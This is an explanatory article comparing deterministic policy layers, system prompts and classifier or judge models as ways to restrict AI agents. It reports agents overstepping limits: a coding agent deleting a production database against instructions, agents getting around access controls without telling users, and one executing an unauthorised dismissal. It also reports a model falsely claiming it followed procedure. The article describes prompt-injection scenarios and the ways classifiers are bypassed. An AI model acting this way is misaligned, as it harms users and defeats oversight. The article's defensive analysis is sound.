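# Deterministic policy enforcement for AI agents, compared with classifiers and system prompts

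## Agents, policies and the places where a rule can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model connected to programs that let it act, for example by sending email, buying goods or running commands. Deterministic policy enforcement restricts an agent with ordinary software. A program outside the model checks each action the model proposes against written rules, and runs the action only if the rules allow it. Developers also restrict agents by writing instructions in the system prompt and relying on the model to follow them, or by using a classifier, a second trained model that looks for forbidden text or actions.

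The word "policy" has different meanings in different fields, several of which Baracaldo (2026) collects in *From Alignment to Access Control*. Security engineers mean access rules, application developers mean constraints on a workflow, and AI researchers often mean norms of behaviour, such as not flattering the user. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the trained model itself. Baracaldo defines a policy as a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once somebody has specified them. This definition excludes laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, at least until someone breaks them down into smaller rules.

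### A household assistant and one request

Take an assistant that three people in one home share: a 9-year-old, a 15-year-old and a parent. It has tools to search a film catalogue, play a title, buy goods and send messages. It can read the family's documents, the children's school records among them, and it will talk freely about whatever anyone brings up. The parent wants three rules:

- Rule A: play no title rated above the user's age.
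- Rule B: send nothing from a child's school records outside the household.
- Rule C: no romantic role-play with anyone under 18.

Now suppose the nine-year-old asks the assistant to put on something scary.

1. The harness, meaning the program around the model, assembles the input. It puts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) first, adds descriptions of the tools and the conversation so far, and ends with the child's words.
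2. The model processes all this and produces text. Here the text is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments: search the catalogue for horror films.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's input.
4. The model proposes a second call, this time to play one of the titles.
5. The harness runs that call and the film starts.
6. The harness passes the outcome back to the model, which produces a reply for the child.

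Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, defines the harness as a loop that runs the model, handles the model's tool calls and determines when to stop. *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page from the software vendor Modular, adds that the harness keeps the state of the conversation. The developer does not fix the order of the steps in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports agents taking anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task.

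Nothing in the living room changes before step 5. Until then, the model has only produced text, and the harness does not have to act on it. The reply in step 6, however, goes straight to the child, so it has its effect when the child reads it, without a tool call.

### Where each control acts

A system prompt acts inside the model. If the developer writes Rule A into it, the rule becomes part of the model's input and makes a forbidden call less likely. Kaptein and colleagues write that an instruction changes the probabilities of the paths, or sequences of steps, that an agent might take, but removes none of them. Training a model to behave in a certain way also acts inside the model. Baracaldo calls relying on prompts alone "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

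A classifier runs alongside the model, scores text or proposed actions for a forbidden property, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A judge model is a general language model that does the same job using a rule written in words. According to *Tether* (2026), many production harnesses already use a second language model to review proposed commands before they run.

A policy layer acts after an agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), built for an airline-booking agent, are a small example. Before any call that would change the database, a gate reads the relevant record and checks, for example, whether the reservation is eligible for cancellation or the baggage is within the allowance. It then allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gate itself doesn't write to the database or consult another model.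 *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence pattern for agents. Its examples are research systems, however, whereas *Tether*'s remark about judge models concerns products.

Where a rule is enforced is separate from how it is enforced, though. A judge model that reviews commands before they run acts at the same point as a policy layer would, but it reaches its decisions differently.

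Where a rule is enforced matters most under prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. In one scenario from Kaptein and colleagues, a customer service agent retrieves a support ticket containing planted instructions and then discloses account data. In the household, a line on a shop's web page might lead the assistant to send a school report to a stranger. The system prompt and the planted line both reach the model as text in the same input, so the model may follow the planted line instead of the system prompt. A policy layer checks the call that the model produces. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such policies, assumes that the attacker may influence which tools the agent calls, with what arguments and in what order. The monitor should block a violating call even if the agent proposes it deliberately,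 but it will not stop an injected instruction to do something the rules permit.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers worked out the design of such a check in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer, but feared that one of them would write a program to get at the others' data. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed building the defence around a reference monitor. Whenever a program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the monitor checks the reference against a list of the kinds of access the program's user has. One can draw the list as a table with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations in the cells. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) credits earlier work on the idea by Lampson and by Graham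 and Denning.

Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. A commercial system of the time shows why these requirements matter. The hardware of a Honeywell computer confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that check whenever it did work on the program's behalf, so the hardware failed the second requirement. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test.

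*Causality Laundering* (2026) claims the same properties for ARM, a proxy between a language model and its tools. Every tool call passes through ARM, as long as the operator gives the tools no other connection. ARM runs in a separate process, where the agent cannot edit ARM's rules, and engineers can test each of its four layers in isolation. Testing the layers in isolation is a weaker condition than Anderson's, which required tests of the whole mechanism that could be shown to be complete.

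The requirement that every action pass through the check, with no route around it, is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and applied it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. If at noon the parent withdraws the 15-year-old's right to buy things, an approval remembered from the morning should no longer count.

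Another of their principles, now usually called default-deny, is to refuse any action that no rule permits. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If somebody leaves an entry out of a list of permitted actions, a legitimate user is refused and complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions lets a forbidden action through, quite possibly without anyone noticing. Default-deny also settles what happens when a fact is missing, so a film with no rating in the catalogue does not play.

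*LEANGUARD* (2026), a recent monitor for agents, has default-deny built into its formula. Let $c$ be the context of a proposed call: the call itself, evidence about the current state of the system, and the history so far. The monitor's decision $D(c)$ is

$$D(c)=\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{r} r(c)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{f}\neg f(c)\;\wedge\;\text{ErrorFree}(c)$$

A call is allowed only if at least one permission $p$ holds, every requirement $r$ holds, no prohibition $f$ holds, and the evaluation finishes without an error. A call is therefore denied if nobody has written a permission that fits it.

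Engineers usually divide such a check among separate components, and Baracaldo recommends doing the same for agents. The enforcement point intercepts the action and holds it. The decision point determines whether the rules allow it. The information point supplies what the decision needs. Baracaldo stores the rules in the information point, while other accounts use it to store the facts that the rules refer to, called attributes. Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, in a guide that the US standards agency NIST updated in 2019, describe decisions that depend on attributes of the person asking, the thing requested, the operation and sometimes the circumstances. Under Rule A, the enforcement point holds the call to the player, the information point looks up the user's age and the film's rating, and the decision point compares them. This separation lets a developer change a rule without rewriting the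 player or the assistant.

This arrangement is only as reliable as the source of its facts. In *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, only the results of real tool calls and the user's own turns can update the store of facts. Because the agent's claims are excluded, an injected sentence saying that the user has approved a transfer has no effect. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies a similar rule to destinations. When registering a tool, the developer fixes where it may send data, so a destination that the model makes up cannot affect the decision. Trusting the user's turns is sensible for a confirmation ("yes, change my flight") but much less sensible for an age, because a nine-year-old can claim to be older.

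Anderson's design does not help with that problem because it assumes the system has already identified its users. A monitor can apply Rule A perfectly to the parent's account while the nine-year-old is holding the remote, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age.

### What "deterministic" means

A policy layer is deterministic if it gives the same decision whenever the request, the stored state and the rules are the same. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, writes this as a condition on any two evaluations $k$ and $k'$ of an action $A$ under policies $P$ in state $S$:

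$$\text{Eval}^{(k)}(A,P,S)=\text{Eval}^{(k')}(A,P,S)$$

The rules and the state may still change. When the child turns twelve, the stored age changes, and the layer allows a film rated 12 that it refused the day before. The state can also include history. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor by an initial state, a function that answers each requested call, and a function that updates the state after each step. Such a monitor is deterministic even though it can allow a message in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon because of what the agent read in between.

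Determinism also doesn't make the agent predictable. Kaptein and colleagues point out that decisions may well vary from run to run, because the model proposes different things. They want determinism so that the audit trail is usable, meaning that an auditor can reproduce a decision from its recorded inputs.

Taken literally, the definition covers more than people usually mean by the word. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold can also return the same verdict for the same text every time, but nobody can tell from its weights which texts it will block. With a written rule, the parent can work out in advance what will happen to a film rated 15.

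The parent cannot conclude that the outcome will be right. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", because a wrong rule, a missing exception or an incomplete fact still produces a wrong decision. In their test, a hand-coded check judged all 20 scenarios correctly. When they removed its rules about combinations of actions, the check was just as deterministic and still got all 12 single-action scenarios right, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. The test was small, and they designed the scenarios and the rules together.

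Incorrect data does the same damage. Suppose a typing error in the catalogue gives an adult film the rating 8 instead of 18. The layer will compare 8 with 9 and play the film for the younger child every time. *Agenra* acknowledges the equivalent case for its own design, in which a compromised directory returns a wrong address and the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. An advantage of a constant error is that whoever finds it can reproduce it and fix it permanently. Until then, anyone who discovers it, including the child, can take advantage of it.

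Careful statements of a monitor's guarantees therefore include conditions. *LEANGUARD* guarantees that the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the monitor's observations match the real state of the system and every consequential call passes through the monitor. This guarantee covers what the system executes, not the model's reasoning or the quality of the policy.

### Removing a tool and refusing its use

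A developer can stop the nine-year-old from buying things either by adding a layer that refuses calls to the purchase tool when a child is using the assistant, or by leaving that tool out of the child's sessions.

Removing a tool is the simpler of the two and leaves less to go wrong, since there is no rule to evaluate and no argument to inspect. Kaptein and colleagues count it as genuine enforcement, because an agent without permission to send email cannot send email. They also note that removal depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action it proposes, not on the action's details or anything that came before. An agent that may read a database and send email can therefore leak the database, and a list of allowed tools does not distinguish that use from a harmless one. Ravindran and Deochake therefore separate the decision to admit a tool from the decision to authorise a particular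 use of it. Network access is fine for looking up the weather but may not be fine just after the agent has read sensitive files.

Removal can also be temporary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a capability monitor, which gives the agent a set of tools at the start and removes some of them once the agent reads from an untrusted source. The decision depends on the source and not the content, so the wording of a planted instruction cannot influence it. However, the agent loses those tools even when the content is harmless.

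In either form, any call to the removed tool must fail. If the harness leaves the purchase tool out of the list it shows the model but would still run a call to it, the developer has only hidden the tool. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* avoids this problem by rejecting calls to unknown tools.

In the household, removing a tool works well enough for purchases by the nine-year-old. It works badly for films, because removing the player to satisfy Rule A would also block every cartoon. For Rule C, the developer has no tool to remove, short of ending conversation altogether.

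## The case for instructions: system prompts and trained behaviour

The first argument for relying on instructions is that a system prompt can express any rule a parent can put into words, while a list of permitted tool calls can express far fewer. Rule C, which bans romantic role-play with anyone under 18, can't be enforced by removing a tool, but it fits in one sentence of a system prompt. So do rules about tone or flattery, or a parent's wish that the assistant give homework hints but not answers.

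The second is context. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents office tasks in which an agent must follow a company's handbook. In one, a colleague asks the agent to schedule exit interviews under a 41-page staff procedure. The procedure's author has since amended it by email, the departing employees have replied with constraints, and the calendar already holds 283 events. A model can combine all this because it reads the emails and the procedure in the same way. A programmer turning the procedure into code would have had to foresee that its author would amend it by email.

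Instructions may also work in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the nine-year-old, who may not buy things, asks for help writing a message to persuade a grandmother to buy them instead. None of the three household rules mentions this. If the instructions give the purchase limit and the parent's reason for it, the model has a fair chance of spotting the problem. If it doesn't, the parent can easily add a sentence to cover the case.

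At least two large AI companies now give their models reasons as well as rules. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude had struggled to apply the company's older guidelines to new situations. Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026) summarises the replacement as a move from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles that keeps a few hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) covers only the general-access models, and some specialised models do not fully fit it, so developers who build on those should not assume the same behaviour.

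OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It separates hard rules that developers and users cannot override from defaults that they can, and adds further rules for users under 18. It also lists considerations for agents to weigh, including avoiding irreversible steps and keeping actions in proportion to the task. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives two reasons for writing down so much guidance that a clever model might work out itself. Intelligence does not settle which trade-offs between values are right, and without a public text, nobody outside the company can tell whether a model's behaviour is a fault or intended.

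### How an instruction comes to have force

A model trained only to predict text will continue an instruction as readily as obey it, so developers train obedience in afterwards. In one stage they show the model demonstrations, meaning examples of good responses, and adjust its weights to make such responses more probable. In another they collect preferences. People, or another model, compare two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same input, and the developers fit a score $r$ so that

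$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards high-scoring responses. According to Azar, Anthropic uses its constitution both to generate training examples and to rank responses.

Models also need a rule for whose instruction to follow when two conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) says its models should rank sources in this order, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, tool. "System" here means messages that carry policies such as OpenAI's own safety rules. "Developer" means the application developer's instructions, which most people would call the system prompt, and "tool" includes text that a tool retrieves. For example, if a developer instructs a maths tutor not to give away answers and a pupil demands one, the model should offer a first step instead.

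OpenAI trains this ranking with small artificial conflicts. For example, a privileged message might limit the model to answering yes or no, followed by a less privileged message designed to make it do something else. A short program checks the response and rewards the model if it followed the privileged instruction. OpenAI kept the tasks simple for three reasons. A model may fail at complicated instructions because it cannot follow them, so its failure wouldn't show how it ranks sources. Judge models make mistakes when assigning rewards. And a model can learn to collect rewards by refusing everything, so the set includes tasks where refusing earns no reward.

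In OpenAI's internal tests, the version of GPT-5 Mini trained this way handled conflicts between developer and user correctly 95% of the time, up from 83%. Its score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 86%. Its chat win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and its preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so OpenAI's heading for these results, "No capability regressions", is slightly overstated.

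Even a perfectly trained ranking would leave the prompt as one input among others. At each step, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ (a word or part of a word) that could come next, given the whole input $x$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The prompt is part of $x$, so it changes the scores. But $e^{z}$ is above zero for any finite $z$, so a forbidden tool call can be extremely improbable and still possible. Many products discard the least likely tokens before choosing one, which excludes some outputs, but the cut-off depends on the probabilities at that moment, not on the developer's rule.

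Small probabilities also add up over long tasks. If an agent breaks a rule with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one breach in $n$ steps is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the chance is about 3% for a task with 30 tool calls and about 95% over a hundred such tasks. These figures are only illustrative, because real failures cluster around hard cases. But a household assistant in daily use would complete a hundred tasks fairly soon.

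### How well models follow a written policy

The best-known tests of policy-following have an agent handle customer service. In tau-bench, which the software company Sierra launched in 2024, the system prompt contains an airline's or a shop's policy, and a second model plays the customer. Its successor, tau²-bench, adds a telecoms company. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes how some tasks require the agent to change the database and others require it to refuse a change. To succeed, the agent must both leave the database in the right final state and tell the customer the right things. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) picks this benchmark partly because refusal is correct in so many of its tasks.

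SOPBench, another test of this kind, covers standard operating procedures. One of its rules, which Baracaldo quotes, lets an agent book a driving test only for someone who is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. The benchmark represents each procedure as code and compares the agent's tool calls with those the code would make.

Models have become fairly good at the older customer-service tasks. In Sierra's announcement of *𝜏³-Bench*, the latest version of its benchmark, text agents that reason before answering score about 85%, against 54% for those that don't. The release also added banking tasks with 698 internal documents, and GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, completed about a quarter of them. When Sierra gave the model the exact documents each task needed, the figure rose to 40%, so its difficulty was largely in applying the rules once it had them.

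An agent can also complete a task correctly but break a rule along the way, for example by changing a booking without first asking the customer to confirm. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabels tau³-bench runs rule by rule and finds at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are small open-weight models, and a single minor violation counts, so these rates do not carry over to the leading systems, but they do show that a completion score is a poor guide to compliance.

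The hardest of these tests, from Panavas and colleagues, has 65 tasks with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The designers changed the thresholds and named authorities for each task, so no two tasks share a policy and a model cannot rely on one it remembers. The agent has to find and open the handbook, which is a file in its workspace. Programs then check 824 criteria, of which 72% cover what the agent should have done and the rest cover what it should not have done. In July 2026, the best of 30 configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every criterion in 36.2% of trials. The best score a month earlier was 21.9%.

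A trial passes only if the model meets every criterion. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one independently 92.5% of the time would pass about 36% of trials. Most of the criteria measure competence at office work, so 36.2% is not the rate at which the model respects a prohibition. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the leaders' scores in the June results, but Panavas and colleagues argue that this is not reassuring, because the missed criterion is frequently an approval or a hold.

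The individual failures are more informative than the totals. In one task, a handbook allows a dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people, but a vice-president who is neither of them orders one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined, and in one of them it had first searched for the authorisation and found none. In a pharmacy task, a laboratory result was one day past its six-month limit. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request to the insurer without opening the result, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nobody was attacking the agents in either task. More reasoning raised some models' scores by two or three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5, and lowered the score of GLM 5.2.

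A short program can compare a date with a limit without error, and it can check many of the other rules in these benchmarks just as reliably. The rules have to be checkable this way because programs do most of the marking. The published scores therefore mostly measure how well instructions work for rules where a policy layer is the obvious alternative, and they are much weaker evidence about rules like Rule C.

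### Hardened prompts under attack

Developers often try to strengthen a system prompt by adding warnings. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 32 model configurations and 2,323 instruction conflicts. In one set of tests, a user asks the model to break a rule in the system prompt. In the other, which tests prompt injection, the user makes an ordinary request and a tool returns text containing a conflicting instruction. Each test used a prompt at one of three levels of strictness. For user conflicts, the middle level adds clauses such as an order to ignore attempts to override the rule, and the strictest also prescribes the wording of the refusal. For injection, the basic level has no warning, the middle level has a brief warning about retrieved text, and the strictest has a detailed warning.

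| Share of tests passed | Basic prompt | Middle | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| User conflicts, mean of 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |
| Injection, mean of 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |
| Injection, Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Injection, Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |

The drop in the first row is partly due to scoring, because at the strictest level a model must both follow the rule and give the prescribed refusal. The last two rows matter more to a developer. Two models that started level ended more than 50 points apart under the same warnings. A prompt that protects one model may do almost nothing for another, so developers have to test the prompt again when they change models.

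The best result for advocates of instructions is Claude Opus 4.6's score of 100.0% on injection at every level, including the one with no warning. This is a strong result, but McCauley and colleagues used a fixed set of templates and did not test an attacker who changes approach after seeing what fails, which is harder to defend against. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested five light defences, including a protective system prompt, on small open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts that used extended reasoning consistently got past them.

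McCauley and colleagues also broke the results down by type of rule, and the pattern counts against using a single control for everything. Against users, models kept to restrictions on topic and stance 93.8% of the time, to a ban on a particular tool 89.5% of the time, and to a ban on all tools only 53.2% of the time. Prompts therefore did worst on the ban on all tools, which a harness can enforce by not running the calls, and best on topic and stance, which can't be checked by inspecting tool calls.

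### The deleted database and "Pretty Please" policies

In 2025, a user of the software company Replit was building an application by describing it to a coding agent, a practice known as vibe coding. The agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data, even though the user had clearly told it to make no changes.

Baracaldo attributes the loss to relying on a "Pretty Please" request to the model where access control was needed. She writes that such requests are both attractive and dangerous because a developer can use them to attempt any policy and will always appear to have one.

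Her evidence covers ordinary errors as well as attacks. She cites a study by Jha and colleagues of agents that ran into harmless faults such as a missing file. In 64.7% of those runs the agent went on to do something dangerous, such as getting around an access control, and in more than half of the dangerous cases it never told the user. She also argues that a well-trained model with a careful prompt is still a single layer of defence, because whatever defeats the model defeats both the training and the prompt.

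One deletion doesn't show how often agents ignore such instructions, and they presumably obey most of the time. But the frequency hardly matters for this rule, because a single violation did severe harm, and giving the agent a read-only database account would have taken very little effort and made the deletion impossible. OpenAI does not claim that training can eliminate such failures. It writes that no training process covers every situation, and that a model can learn to give the right outputs for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new ones.

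Baracaldo grants that there is nothing wrong with a prompt that guides the model's plans. An agent that doesn't know the rules will keep proposing forbidden calls, and if a policy layer refuses them all, the user is protected but no work gets done. Kaptein and colleagues define good governance as completing as much useful work as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget, so staying within the budget by blocking everything is not enough. They also warn that a constraint can push an agent onto a path nobody anticipated. An agent that understands why a call was refused seems less likely to look for another route, though none of these studies measures that.

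Some rules can be handled only by soft methods. Baracaldo gives the example of flattery, which researchers still struggle to define, and accepts that a method without guarantees is the best available for it. Her advice to prefer a hard mechanism applies where the rule is concrete enough for one. Long policies are also difficult to enforce with hard mechanisms. Panavas and colleagues favour fixed checks for hard controls, but they describe self-enforcement by the model as the only option that companies can currently deploy for handbooks of the size they tested. Without instructions, the many pages that nobody has yet turned into code would in practice not be enforced at all.

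### The three household rules in a prompt

For Rule A, the prompt must include the child's age, and the model needs the film's rating. Given both, the model will usually compare them correctly. If a nine-year-old asks for something scary, it can also search for ghost stories suitable for that age from the start, which is more useful than refusing. However, a plausible claim, such as "Mum said I could", can persuade the model to break the rule. The vice-president's email contained a claim of this kind, and GPT-5.5 acted on it even though the rule was available in writing.

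Rule B forbids sending anything from a child's school records outside the household. The model has an advantage over a list of permitted tools because its input contains both the school record and the message it is about to send. It may also recognise that "he's behind in reading" comes from the school report even though the wording is different. But planted text enters through the same input. In the closest test by McCauley and colleagues, models resisted an injected request for the details of somebody else's support ticket 86.8% of the time on average, a rate that a parent would not accept for school records.

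Instructions and training have most to offer on Rule C, since they act while the model is composing the reply. The 93.8% for topic and stance is encouraging, but a major limitation is that every test had a single user turn. Role-play tends to develop over many turns, and a conversation can become romantic without any one message that plainly asks for it. If the 15-year-old is using the parent's account, the prompt will describe an adult, and the model can infer otherwise only from the conversation.

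## The case for classifiers and judge models

A developer can also use a second model only to check whether the child's conversation with the assistant breaks Rule C. That model still reads the child's words, but it doesn't have to continue a story or satisfy a user.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier gives a text $x$ a score $s(x)$, and the harness blocks the text when $s(x)\geq\theta$, where $\theta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A judge model works the same way if the developer asks it for a score. It can also answer yes or no, which amounts to a score with the threshold already fixed.

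The developer also chooses what to score. An input check scores the child's message before the assistant's model receives it. An output check scores the reply. If the product displays replies word by word, the output check has to score unfinished text and cut off a failing reply partway. An action check scores a proposed tool call. For Rule C, the output check matters most, because a romantic reply breaks the rule no matter who started the romance, and there is no tool call to score.

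Two error rates describe how well the check works at a given threshold:

$$\beta(\theta)=P(s(x)<\theta\mid x\text{ forbidden}),\qquad \alpha(\theta)=P(s(x)\geq\theta\mid x\text{ permitted})$$

Here $\beta$ is the miss rate and $\alpha$ the false-block rate. Raising the threshold lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$.

Some invented figures for Rule C show what such rates mean. Suppose the assistant exchanges 100,000 messages with children and 1% of them break the rule. The classifier misses 2% of forbidden messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of permitted ones. It then lets through 20 of the 1,000 forbidden messages and blocks 495 of the 99,000 permitted ones, so about a third of the messages it blocks are permitted. If only 0.1% of messages break the rule, the same classifier lets through two forbidden messages, but about five in six of its blocks are mistakes.

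A 2% miss rate also offers less protection against a teenager who keeps trying. If 50 tries were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Real tries are not independent. Sending the same message 50 times to a classifier with fixed weights is no better than sending it once, and slight rewordings tend to fail together. But someone who changes the message in response to each refusal can do better than 64%. A wording that gets through once will probably keep working for anyone who hears of it until the developer changes the classifier.

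### Classifiers trained for the purpose

Meta's Llama Guard models are small open language models fine-tuned to sort text into categories of harmful content. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes them as content moderators that ignore what an action does. Their verdict on a command that deletes every file depends on the surrounding text, not on the deletion being irreversible.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of examples. On a small set of labelled tool calls, it caught 85% of violations and falsely blocked 9% of permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, it caught only 54% of the attackers' goals, with 10% false blocks. The label "guardrail" is therefore little help to a developer, who needs to know the error rate on their own kind of violation.

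Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written constitution, a set of rules about what is allowed and forbidden in one subject area. (This is separate from the constitution that shapes Claude's general behaviour.) When the rules change, Anthropic can quickly generate new training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more compute and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

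Scoring the two sides of a conversation separately was a weakness, because a reply can look innocent to anyone who has not read the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores each part of a reply together with the conversation that led to it. Rule C also requires this context, because a line like "I'll wait for you by the gate" could come from an adventure story or a romance.

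The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the protected model computes internally as it writes. The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already computed those numbers. It monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

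$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The first stage can have a low threshold for flagging, since a false alarm there only leads to a second check. To compare designs, testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

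| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Added cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and hard to dispute. The evidence for the robustness ranking is weaker, because even at the two-stage cascade's rate, one would expect fewer than two vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Anthropic also advertises a fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that fall seems to come from something other than the new architecture.

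### Judges in front of tool calls

A judge model takes its rules in plain language, so it doesn't need new training for each one. Google offers such a judge for tool calls, called semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains that a gateway intercepts each response from the agent's model. The gateway sends any proposed tool call to the judge, along with the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the customer's rules in plain English. The judge checks whether the call fits the user's request and whether it breaks a rule. If the call fails either check, it never runs, and a denial with a reason replaces it. In reference monitor terms, the gateway is the enforcement point and the judge is the decision point.

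*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's demonstration with a finance team's agent. Under the demonstration's one rule, unreleased quarterly results can go only to company addresses before the earnings announcement, however urgent the request or senior the requester. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. When hidden text in a planning document leads the agent to propose deleting some drafts, the judge denies that too because the user never asked for it.

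A short program could check the addresses in that example, but it could not tell whether an email contains unreleased results. Another of Google's examples, refusing refunds above $75, needs no language model.

Google acknowledges the judge's limits. Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Pogorelec, warns that verdicts may vary and recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The judge does not evaluate streamed responses, so it does not protect agents that stream their model's output. Customers must put any fact a rule depends on, such as the date of the announcement, in the agent's instructions. Google Cloud presents the judge as an addition to fixed access controls, which it still calls essential.

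Google's pages give no error rates, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives them for a judge that reviews the actions of the company's coding agent. Fixed rules first allow actions such as reading files or editing them inside the project. The judge reviews the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tools' output. This prevents the agent from talking the judge into approving an action, and it keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the judge directly. However, it also means the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number in a "cancel" command or made it up.

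This judge also works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flags.

| | False blocks (10,000 real calls) | Misses (52 real cases of overreach) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

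The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission for the action. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

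### Meaning, updates and measured errors

The main reason to accept such errors is that classifiers and judge models, like the assistant's own model, can apply rules about meaning. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for using models to guard Uber's customer-facing agents in *Persona Guardrail*. They argue that fixed rules are hard to extend across many different agents and often miss attacks that depend on context.

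The guardrail checks the user's request and the agent's final reply against a written description of what the agent is for and what it should refuse. On its developers' own benchmark, it wrongly approved 4.7% of forbidden items, compared with 25.0% for a general-purpose judge. It detected 93.5% of requests outside the agent's job, up from 57.3%. But it does not inspect the actions in between, so an agent could take a harmful step and still finish with an acceptable reply.

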